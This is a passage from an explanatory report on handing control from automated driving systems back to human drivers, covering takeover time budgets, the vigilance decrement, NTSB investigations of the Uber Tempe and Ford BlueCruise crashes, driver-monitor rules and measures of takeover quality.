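Liang and colleagues derived a rule from these answers. If the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, the system adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds; otherwise it adds 5.30 seconds. The rule's average error in matching the drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds. However, none of the drivers experienced an adaptive budget, and their preferences don't measure safety.

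The rule also has a jump that gives some slower drivers less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, while one with a prediction of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. Their linear formula avoids this because the total rises steadily with the prediction, from 8.7 seconds for a three-second prediction to 10.4 for a five-second one.

Before the request goes out, any adaptive budget also needs a forecast of how long the particular driver will take to respond. Sensors in the wheel and pedals can help judge whether the driver is physically ready, and a cabin camera can track where they are looking. But if the forecast is an average, the buffer still has to cover the slow responses. With the distribution from the worked example, a three-second forecast and a 6.35-second buffer, 0.4% of drivers have made no input when the budget runs out, and another 1.2%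 respond with less than two seconds left.

According to Liang and colleagues, Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds to take over. Eriksson noted in a later lecture that the UN rule for automated lane keeping uses the same figure, and has the car start its own risk-reducing manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. In the worked example, 0.27% of takeovers, or 2,700 in every million, take longer than that, so the car needs an automatic fallback even when the time limit is generous.

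### How well experiments predict takeovers on the road

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used a real car. Drivers may take over more slowly in a simulator than on the road, since a virtual crash can't hurt anyone. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* describes a follow-up to Eriksson's experiment, done on a real road with a similar group of people. The average transition was about 30% faster than in the simulator. Those drivers were watching the car drive, so the comparison may not hold for drivers who are reading.

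Liang and colleagues calculated an even shorter average, 1.14 seconds, from 1,143 takeovers in reports from four vehicle manufacturers. Manufacturers usually put trained test drivers in such cars to watch for trouble, so this figure is a poor guide to how quickly a customer using a laptop would respond.

Other features of the experiments probably make people look faster than they would be in ordinary use. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that participants know they are in an experiment. Liang and colleagues sent their requests 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over, and Eriksson sent one every 30 to 45 seconds. On a real trip, the system may have driven for an hour without a takeover request. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment in which longer periods of automated driving led to slower reactions and sharper avoidance manoeuvres.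 They also found that many studies recruited whoever was easily available.

The tasks also differ, since most experimenters assign everyone a single task, often a memory test, which makes conditions easy to compare, whereas people in their own cars switch between messages, videos and snacks. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 drivers and found that task variety and frequent switching both significantly affected takeovers. In a more extreme case, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator experiment in which some participants could sleep in a reclined seat. When a takeover was due, the seat raised them upright and they had 30 seconds to take over, with an alarm that became continuous for the last five.

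In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who didn't respond before the collision had no takeover time to record, so the average left them out. In the worked example, a seven-second budget removes the slowest 2.1% of drivers from the data. The mean falls only slightly, from 3.00 to 2.88 seconds, but the standard deviation drops from 1.50 to 1.26. A designer who fits a lognormal curve to those two figures will estimate the 99th percentile at 7.0 seconds instead of 8.1, and conclude that a seven-second budget covers 99% of drivers. To avoid this error, researchers should report how many people didn't respond in time, along with the individual times of those who did.

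de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) make a broader criticism: most takeover experiments bear little resemblance to real automated driving. De Winter is also an author of the 129-study meta-analysis, and Stanton worked with Eriksson on the simulator study, so these critics know the method well.

Compared with a simulator, real danger probably shortens the typical takeover, while tiredness, rare requests and absorbing tasks probably lengthen the slowest ones. Because the slowest takeovers determine the time budget, a designer can't simply take 30% off a simulator result. The experiments more reliably show what helps or hinders a takeover, for instance that a handheld phone slows people down or that a sound works better than a visual message alone. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a general safe budget.

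### Finding enough road

A time budget is only useful if the car can recognise its limit that far ahead. In ten seconds, a car travels 333 metres at 120 km/h and 167 metres at 60 km/h. The car can get the positions of motorway exits and known roadworks from a map, and Eriksson sees no reason to give drivers short notice of these. A stopped car around a bend is much harder to detect early, and Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors or radio messages from other vehicles.

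If a car travelling at 120 km/h detects an obstacle 200 metres ahead, it reaches the obstacle in six seconds, and in the worked example 4.4% of drivers haven't responded by then. If the car starts braking gently as it sends the request, slowing by 2 metres per second every second, it takes nearly eight seconds to reach the obstacle, and the share falls to about 1.1%. At a steady 80 km/h, the driver would have nine seconds, and the share would be 0.5%. Even if the sensors' range can't be extended, the designer can give drivers more time by limiting the speed at which they may use the system.

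## Keeping a supervising driver able to notice a failure

The time budgets in the previous section start when the system sends a takeover request. A system that hasn't detected its own failure sends no request, so the driver has to spot the problem by watching the road. At Level 2 this is the driver's job by design, but a driver may also have to do it because a built-in warning fails. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, covers about 3.2 million Teslas with the driver assistance feature Full Self-Driving. Their software should detect when poor visibility has degraded the feature and warn the driver, but NHTSA suspects that it fails to do so. Earlier in the same inquiry, NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

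### Watching for something that rarely happens

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss more targets the longer they kept watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this with a clock test, published in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank dial, taking one small step every second. At irregular moments, 12 times per half-hour or about once in 150 steps, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. In a two-hour session, observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each later one. This decline in detecting rare events the longer someone watches for them is called the vigilance decrement.

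Mackworth also found that observers kept up their early performance if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if they were told after each signal whether they had caught it. A driver on a long motorway trip usually gets neither the rest nor the feedback.

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether the same decline occurs in a car. People watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes while a simulated car drove itself. Their detection rate fell steeply during the drive and their reactions slowed. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, so they were not simply relaxing while the car drove.

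In the same team's follow-up, reported by Rice University, 60 licensed drivers had to distinguish cars that had stopped dangerously at intersections, sticking out into the driver's lane, from cars that had stopped safely. In the first ten minutes, drivers got at best about 88% right. Accuracy then fell by between 7% and 21% over the 40 minutes, which would bring 88% down to somewhere between 67% and 82%. These drivers knew exactly what to look for, unlike a driver on the road.

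Rarity can cause misses even in someone who isn't tired. Suppose each road scene gives the driver an impression of danger with strength $x$. For harmless scenes $x$ averages 0, for hazardous ones it averages $d$, and in both cases it varies around the average with a standard deviation of 1. If a share $p$ of scenes are hazardous, an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a hazard only when $x$ exceeds

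$$c = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

When $d=3$, hazards are fairly easy to recognise. If half the scenes are hazardous, the threshold is 1.5 and the observer misses 7% of hazards. If 1% are hazardous, the threshold rises to 3.03 and the observer, with the same eyesight, misses 51%.

The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 99 times worse, the best threshold for the rare hazards falls back to 1.5. A driver who kept in mind how bad a crash would be would therefore stay easy to alarm, but months of uneventful trips make that difficult.

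### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why designers keep giving people this job. She was writing about industrial plants such as chemical works, where designers considered operators unreliable and so automated as much as they could. The operators were left with whatever the designers couldn't automate, which usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

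People are bad at both watching an automated system and taking over from it. Their attention declines the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and an understanding of the current situation that operators normally build up by controlling the process themselves. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than ordinary operation. Adding an alarm doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, since they give operators the least practice.

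Better automation can make drivers worse supervisors, even though they get practice on trips without it. If a system has $f$ dangerous failures per 1,000 hours and the driver misses a share $m$ of them, the expected number of crashes per 1,000 hours is $fm$. A system that fails once in 1,000 hours, with a driver who misses 2% of failures, crashes once in 50,000 hours. A system ten times as reliable crashes more often, about once in 33,000 hours, if its driver trusts it so much that they miss 30%.

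*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, cites evidence that drivers do relax in this way. In one study, drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a later generation of a manufacturer's system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with the earlier one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that cars with partial automation crashed no less often than the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. The comparison covered Nissans and BMWs from the 2013 to 2017 and 2017 to 2019 model years, so it may not apply to newer systems.

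### Seeing the hazard and not acting

A driver can also watch the road properly and still crash, as Victor and colleagues showed on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). They had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour. Then a vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large garbage bag in the lane, and the automation did not respond.

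Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits and the drivers' duty to supervise. Still, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues concluded that many drivers had expected the car to deal with it. The car's half hour of faultless driving may have influenced them more than the instructions did. A monitor that checks only gaze and hands would not have flagged the drivers who crashed.

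### When looking away made no difference

*Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016) reports a result that seems to contradict the concern about distraction. People sat in a parked car and did visual tasks of various lengths. A projector then showed them a hazardous or harmless road scene, and they pressed a button if they saw a hazard. How long they had looked away didn't affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how quickly they responded. Glaser and colleagues suggest that such hazards capture attention automatically once in view.

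A simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, found that how long drivers looked away did matter. The drivers steered manually. Infrequently, a hazard appeared just after they looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before a collision would have occurred without a response. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond and collided more often, while those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

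The results probably differ because the drivers in Glaser and colleagues' experiment were expecting hazards. Every task ended with a scene to judge, while Horrey and Wickens's drivers rarely met a hazard. Two laboratory studies that the NTSB cites show how much expectation matters. When half of the video clips contained a hazard, people could recognise a sudden one after watching for less than half a second. When only 1% of the clips contained one, people who saw brief clips missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

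Glaser and colleagues also tested imminent hazards, which are much easier to notice than distant ones. A driver recognises that a car ahead has stopped largely because its image grows. For a car of width $W$, approached at speed $v$ and reached in $t$ seconds, the visual angle grows at a rate of about

$$\dot\theta \approx \frac{W}{v\,t^2}.$$

People start to notice that an approaching object's image is growing when it grows at roughly 0.003 radians per second. At 120 km/h, the image of a stationary car 1.8 metres wide reaches that rate only 4.2 seconds before impact. It grows at less than a third of that rate eight seconds before impact, and at eight times that rate 1.5 seconds before impact. A hazard that captures attention automatically may do so too late for the driver to avoid it.

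The button test also started timing when the scene appeared, whereas on a road the hazard gets closer while the driver looks away. And participants could press the button without judging whether the car would brake by itself, which is the judgment Victor and colleagues' drivers got wrong. Glaser and colleagues' result is good evidence for the narrower claim that an alert that draws the driver's eyes to a close, obvious hazard can work however long they have been looking away. The system can send that alert only if it detects the hazard.

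### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes with one operator on board, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
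|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down, or about to |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects her, and the software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
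| 1.5 | It classifies her as unknown again, partly in the path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the path and starts a one-second delay | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car starts to slow gently and an alert sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering switches off the automation | Turns the wheel |
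| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors had picked up Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software predicted her path incorrectly. It discarded the record of her previous movements each time it reclassified her, and it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay so the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. The engineers relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the system gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

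An attentive operator could have stopped in time. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs about 58 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in three seconds at that speed. The NTSB found that the operator's personal phone was streaming a television programme and that the operator had looked down for about a third of the trip. It ruled out impairment and fatigue in the operator. Tests found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood, which may help explain why she crossed in front of the car but not why the operator failed to see her.

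A camera filmed the operator throughout, but no software analysed the footage during the drive, so the camera produced no warning. Uber's supervisors could have reviewed recordings of earlier trips but rarely did. The car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking were off while Uber's system was driving.

### San Antonio, February 2024

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Unlike the Uber car, it monitored the driver in real time, using a camera on the steering column. It gave an alert if the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. A look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer.

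On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in this mode hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of an interstate at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The NTSB recovered this record:

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | What the monitor did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Away from the road for at least 5 s | Chime and visual alert |
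| 8 | Away from the road for at least 5 s | Chime and visual alert |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | No alert |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | Timer reset |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | No alert |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | Timer reset |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | No alert |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | Timer reset |

In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, but the monitor classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Counting the earlier alerts, the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

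His look at the road 3.6 seconds before impact was probably his last chance to stop in time. When that look ended, the Honda was about 107 metres ahead. If he had recognised the danger by then and taken 1.5 seconds to react, he would have had 57 metres left, almost exactly what hard braking on a dry road requires. But by the formula above, the Honda's image was growing at only 0.004 to 0.005 radians per second during that look, barely fast enough to notice. The image was growing about five times as fast by his next look, but by then it was too late to stop.

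An attentive driver would have had much longer, because the road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on, and another driver had changed lanes to avoid it shortly before. The Ford driver later told police he had seen only "a black thing".

It is unclear what the car's forward sensors detected, because the module that should have stored this didn't record the crash. Data from other modules show that automatic emergency braking was on but the system never requested braking. Adaptive cruise control would not have slowed the car even if the sensors had detected the Honda, because Ford designed it so that when the car is travelling above 65 mph, it ignores vehicles it has never detected moving.

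Alcohol probably played no part in the Ford driver's behaviour, since police evaluated him at the scene and found no signs of intoxication. The Honda driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal standard for presumed impairment, which may be why the Honda had stopped there. One of the Ford driver's phones showed no calls or texts in the three hours before the crash. The NTSB couldn't get the records for a second phone, but the glances at the central screen are enough to explain the crash.

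### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on an interstate in Philadelphia, killing both their drivers. One car had broken down and the other driver had stopped to help. The Ford was doing 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. This time the NTSB recovered data from the forward sensors:

| Seconds before impact | Forward sensors | Driver and monitor |
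|---|---|---|
| 86 | No data | Hands-free mode starts |
| 26 | No data | Alert for at least 5 s of looking away |
| 23 | No data | Monitor registers eyes on the road |
| 2.0 and 1.8 | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead, to the right | Monitor registers eyes on the road |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle | Monitor registers eyes on the road |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, at the lowest confidence level | Monitor registers eyes on the road |
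| 0.2 to 0 | The system requests a collision warning | No response |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai that had just swerved around the stopped cars. Emergency braking required a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the system's confidence that the stationary vehicle was a threat stayed at 0. If the collision warning sounded, it came too late for the driver to act.

The monitor registered the driver's gaze on the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a picture it took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her position in a similar car and asked a volunteer to look straight at a phone held there. The monitor consistently registered the volunteer as looking through the windshield.

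Alcohol explains more here than in San Antonio. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the legal standard of 0.08, and tests also found cannabis. Phone records show no call or text then, though they wouldn't show the use of other apps. The evidence can't separate the effects of alcohol, speed and any phone use, and the NTSB treats them as a combination. Her speed alone shortened the clear view of the stopped cars from 7.9 seconds to about 5, and the swerving Hyundai may have shortened it further.

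Hands-free mode had been on for less than a minute and a half when this crash happened, so the vigilance decrement that Greenlee and colleagues measured over 40 minutes did not cause it. Drivers can stop supervising almost immediately if they already trust the system or are impaired.

### Ford's explanation

Ford told the NTSB that its cruise control ignores stationary objects at high speed because the sensors can mistake signs, overpasses or bridge supports for stopped cars. Needless sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. Ford said its balance between missed hazards and false braking was consistent with the rest of the industry. It also said it did not expect current systems that combine radar and cameras to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these, at night and at motorway speed.

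Ford suggested that the San Antonio data were missing because a sudden loss of power had stopped the recording, although the NTSB points out that the car's hazard lights were still flashing afterwards. Ford also noted that drivers who look at distant places inside the car, such as the floor, must look at the road for longer to reset the distraction timer, but this didn't apply to the San Antonio driver.

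The concern about false braking is reasonable, since every detector of rare events faces the same trade-off, but acting on it leaves the driver as the main protection against hitting a stopped car. Hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph the cruise control didn't respond to stopped cars, a limit the owner's manual didn't mention. The driver monitor also allowed almost continuous glances at a screen. Each of these choices might be acceptable if the driver always watched the road, but together they left no backup if the driver looked away.

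### The openpilot investigation

A similar US investigation of comma.ai began in 2026. The company sells a $999 device that drivers attach to the windshield and connect to the car's electronics. Its software, openpilot, uses a neural network trained on human driving to steer and, in some cars, to control speed. A camera watches the driver for distraction and drowsiness. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports more than 350 compatible car models.

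NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation on 21 September 2026 covering about 30,000 devices and five crashes in which cars hit stopped, slow or merging vehicles in their own lane. Three people died and up to 11 were hurt. *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, links one of the crashes to a February 2026 collision in Louisiana. A Toyota running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers, hit an empty police car stopped in a traffic lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died.

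As of early October, NHTSA hadn't established that openpilot caused any of the crashes. The Chinese car-industry publication 汽车商业评论 points out in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) that a device can be switched on without controlling the car. In some models openpilot only steers, and the car's original cruise control does the braking. Investigators therefore have to work out who or what was controlling the brakes in each crash, where the driver was looking and what the camera registered.

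Another Chinese site, 快科技, reports in *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026) that the modified versions bypass some of the official version's safety limits. If a developer changed the driver monitoring, the crash would be weak evidence of how well the official monitoring works.

According to IT之家, comma.ai had not replied to questions by late September. The company's website already warned that openpilot may perform worse with stationary vehicles ahead, that the software limits how hard it brakes, and that drivers must always be able to take over immediately. The investigation may take a long time. NHTSA's Tesla visibility inquiry, opened in October 2024, took 17 months to move from the preliminary stage to an engineering analysis.

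### How well the remedies work

Camera monitoring is a clear improvement on sensing force on the steering wheel. In a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the driver had used Tesla's Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the car had detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. A wheel sensor also can't tell where the driver is looking. But a camera's value depends heavily on its rules. The NTSB compares Ford's rules with those the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) sets for its top safety ratings:

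| | Ford's monitor in the two crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Alert after repeated short looks away | None | 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The phone rule addresses the Philadelphia crash. The other rules would have alerted the San Antonio driver at least two seconds earlier than the alert he got eight seconds before impact. It is uncertain whether they would have alerted him again after that. If he looked at the road for two full seconds after the chime, the count would have restarted, and he would then have looked away for less than ten seconds before the crash. This comparison shows which gaps the rules close, but not whether they reduce crashes. IIHS and the magazine *Consumer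 Reports* had both rated BlueCruise favourably against other systems.

Alerts return a driver's eyes to the road only briefly. In San Antonio, the driver touched the wheel within two seconds of each of two earlier hands-on reminders. He also looked up after the alert 29 seconds before the crash, but received another within 21 seconds. Frequent reminders can become routine. In a study of everyday driving that the NTSB cites, drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

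Ford's alerts escalate from a visual message or chime to a continuous sound and vibration, then to braking. Neither driver triggered anything beyond the first chime, because a short look at the road cancelled the sequence. Escalation can help with a driver who has fallen asleep or collapsed, but not with one who keeps glancing up. The drivers in Victor and colleagues' study are a harder problem, because they needed no reminder to look at the road.

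A lockout temporarily stops a driver who repeatedly ignores the road from using the system. Unlike a chime alone, it gives drivers a reason to pay attention before the next alert. However, there is little evidence of how well lockouts work. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger Autopilot alerts and to suspend Autopilot access for drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise it. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had it. The recall changed several things at once, so the effect of the suspensions can't be separated from that of the other changes.

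A lockout can also be dangerous if it starts at the wrong moment. If BlueCruise had shut off at the San Antonio driver's second alert, he would have had to take control at 75 mph, eight seconds from a stopped car. The system should keep driving until the driver has clearly taken over, and only then refuse to start again. A lockout based on repeated alerts might not have applied in Philadelphia, because the recorded data for that trip show only one alert.

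Limits on where the system runs don't depend on the driver's attention. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on highways that Ford has mapped and approved, whereas 快科技 reports that openpilot works on any road, with set speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB supports such restrictions, but both Ford crashes happened on approved roads. One happened in a work zone with narrowed lanes, which still met Ford's requirements.

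The case for speed limits is stronger, because lower speeds give both the driver and the emergency brakes more time. The NTSB concluded that at the posted 45 mph, the Philadelphia car's collision systems would have been more likely to warn the driver earlier or make the crash less severe. It wants Ford to restrict how far above the limit drivers can set the automation. Drivers could set it up to 20 mph over the limit, even with the speed-limit feature on.

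A US rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night. A manufacturer could limit hands-free driving to the highest speed at which its emergency braking avoids a collision in that test. The braking would still reduce injuries at somewhat higher speeds. The NTSB calculated that a car doing 74 mph that starts braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. One study put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

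Training doesn't remove the need for any of this. The NTSB ruled out inexperience and poor knowledge of the system as factors in Tempe, so the problem was the operator's inattention. Google saw a similar problem when it lent self-driving test cars to employees for their highway commutes. The employees had promised to watch the road and knew that a camera was filming them, but one turned around at 65 mph to look for a phone charger in the back seat. Google then gave up on building a car that needs its driver to supervise.

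A company has more control over working conditions when it uses professional drivers. It can ban phones, limit shifts, review recordings and put a second person in the car. Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one a few months before the Tempe crash. After the crash, it went back to two, added real-time monitoring with alerts and kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking on. Because Uber made these changes together, nobody can tell how much each one helped. A two-person crew, unlike a driver alone in their own car, can also take turns using Mackworth's alternating half-hours, which are still among the best-tested remedies for the vigilance decrement.

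## Carrying out the transfer of control

A supervisor who notices a failure in time still has to bring the machine under control. Takeover time ends at the supervisor's first deliberate input, but at that point a car may still be drifting out of its lane, or a robot may be about to drop what it is holding.

### How long drivers take to settle

After the first input, a driver has to deal with whatever prompted the takeover and then return to ordinary driving, centred in the lane at a steady speed. Steering is a loop in which the driver turns the wheel, sees how the car responds and corrects. A driver who has been reading for 20 minutes has no recent sense of how strongly the car responds to the wheel.

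That response depends heavily on speed. Ignoring tyre slip, turning the steering wheel by an angle $\theta$ at speed $v$ pushes the car sideways with an acceleration of about

$$a \approx \frac{v^2\theta}{nL},$$

where $n$ is the steering ratio (how many degrees the steering wheel turns for each degree at the road wheels) and $L$ is the distance between the axles. With $n=16$ and $L=2.7$ metres, 10 degrees of steering produces 0.8 m/s² at 50 km/h and 3.1 m/s² at 100 km/h. A driver who switched on the automation in slow traffic and takes over at full speed could therefore steer four times too hard.

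Russell, Harbott and colleagues, in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, studied a related problem in a real car by changing the steering ratio from the one drivers had last used. Harbott explains in Popular Science's *New study* that when the steering was more sensitive, drivers' steering oscillated more and they tended to overshoot the first big movement of a lane change. Ilana Nisky, another of the researchers, adds that knowing about the change can't replace practice with it, so a message on the dashboard would not be enough.

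Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how long drivers take to settle into manual driving when there is no emergency. They analysed data from 37 people who drove a simulated motorway with gentle bends and a 70 mph limit. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

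For the first ten seconds of manual driving, the car's position in the lane hardly varied and drivers made few fine steering corrections. Both the variation and the corrections then increased sharply, and they settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel more than a kilometre.

Merat and colleagues interpret the quiet first ten seconds as a lag before drivers resumed control. The drivers must have been steering, since the car covered about 300 metres of a road with bends, but they probably made few corrections. Anyone who measured only those ten seconds might have concluded that the takeover went well.

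When the automation switched off because of inattention, drivers took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road, and their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. They made fewer steering corrections than after the predictable switch-offs, although their lane keeping was not significantly worse. These results are another reason to keep the automation on until a distracted driver has clearly taken over.

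*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) found much shorter settling times in 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments. People played a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove through a city, then took over for events such as a crosswalk or a complicated intersection. A measure counted as stable once it no longer differed significantly from its later values. Steering settled about 8 seconds after the driver took over, and speed settled after 8 to 10 seconds. Heart rate took more than 10 seconds, and skin conductance, a sign of arousal, hadn't settled by the end of the period analyzed.

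The analysis covered at most 17 seconds after each takeover, so it could not have detected a settling time of 35. The same paper reviews earlier work by Kim and colleagues, by Riahi Samani and Mishra, and by a Zhang and colleagues who studied lane keeping, with widely varying results:

| Study | How the researchers judged stability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merat and colleagues | Lane position and fine steering | 35–40 s |
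| *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* | Variation in steering angle | 8 s |
| Kim and colleagues, three experiments | Driver said "stable" | Averages of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 s |
| Riahi Samani and Mishra | Probability of unsafe driving | Clearly lower only after 20 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | Time spent outside the lane | Still poor after 5 minutes for about a quarter of drivers |

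*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* recommends a time budget that covers both the driver's response and the settling afterwards. A three-second response and eight seconds of settling would need 11 seconds, more than most experiments allow. That is longer than drivers need to get around an obstacle, since every driver in Liang and colleagues' simulator managed it with seven seconds. The settling time matters more when a handover comes shortly before a sharp bend or a busy merge, because the driver then faces a second demand while the first is still affecting their steering.

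### Measuring the quality of a takeover

Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers and sorted their measures of quality into five groups:

| Group | Common measures | Usual sign of a good takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Shortest time to collision, distance to the obstacle, number of collisions | Large margin, no collision |
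| Speed | Average speed, strongest acceleration or deceleration | No extreme values |
| Lane position | Spread around the lane centre, largest offset | Small values |
| Steering | Spread of wheel angles, number of reversals | Smooth movement |
| Braking | How far and how fast the pedal moves | Gentle use |

A takeover can score well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a driver takes over at 100 km/h with a stationary car 100 metres ahead. The table compares two ways of braking, on a road where the tyres can provide 9 m/s² of acceleration in any direction. A second car follows 1.5 seconds behind. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 m/s².

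| | Hard braking (8 m/s²) | Moderate braking (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left to the stationary car | 52 m | 4 m |
| Shortest time to collision | 3.6 s | 1.3 s |
| Sideways acceleration still available for steering | 4.1 m/s² | 8.1 m/s² |
| Car behind | Hits the braking car | Stops 32 m behind it |

Hard braking gives much larger margins ahead, but it causes a collision behind and leaves half as much grip for steering. Braking and steering share the same tyre grip, so the grip left for steering is $\sqrt{9^2-a^2}$, where $a$ is the deceleration. If the driver brakes hard and then swerves, the car is more likely to slide.

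Doubek, Loosveld and colleagues point out in *Takeover Quality* that peak deceleration also ignores how dangerous the situation was. They instead compare the driver's path with the best one a trajectory-planning program can find for the same situation. In the example, braking at 3.9 m/s² would have been just enough to stop the car in time, so 8 m/s² was about twice what was necessary. If the stationary car had been only 50 metres away, stopping in time would have required 7.7 m/s², and braking at 8 m/s² would have been close to ideal.

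Some measures are ambiguous even on their own. Cao and colleagues treat frequent steering reversals as a sign of distraction, while Merat and colleagues treat more steering corrections as a sign that drivers had properly resumed control. Lane position can vary widely because a driver is weaving or because the driver correctly changed lanes.

*Coming Back into the Loop*, a simulator study of 75 drivers by Louw, Markkula and colleagues, found that how quickly people took over was largely independent of how well they avoided the hazard. Takeover times are also hard to compare across studies because researchers measure them differently. Cao and colleagues found that researchers stopped the clock at steering angles anywhere from 0.25 to 10 degrees. A designer comparing two warning systems should therefore define takeover time beforehand and report safety margins, peak forces and settling time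 separately, because a combined score could look good for smooth steering despite a crash risk.

### When the operator's device doesn't match the robot

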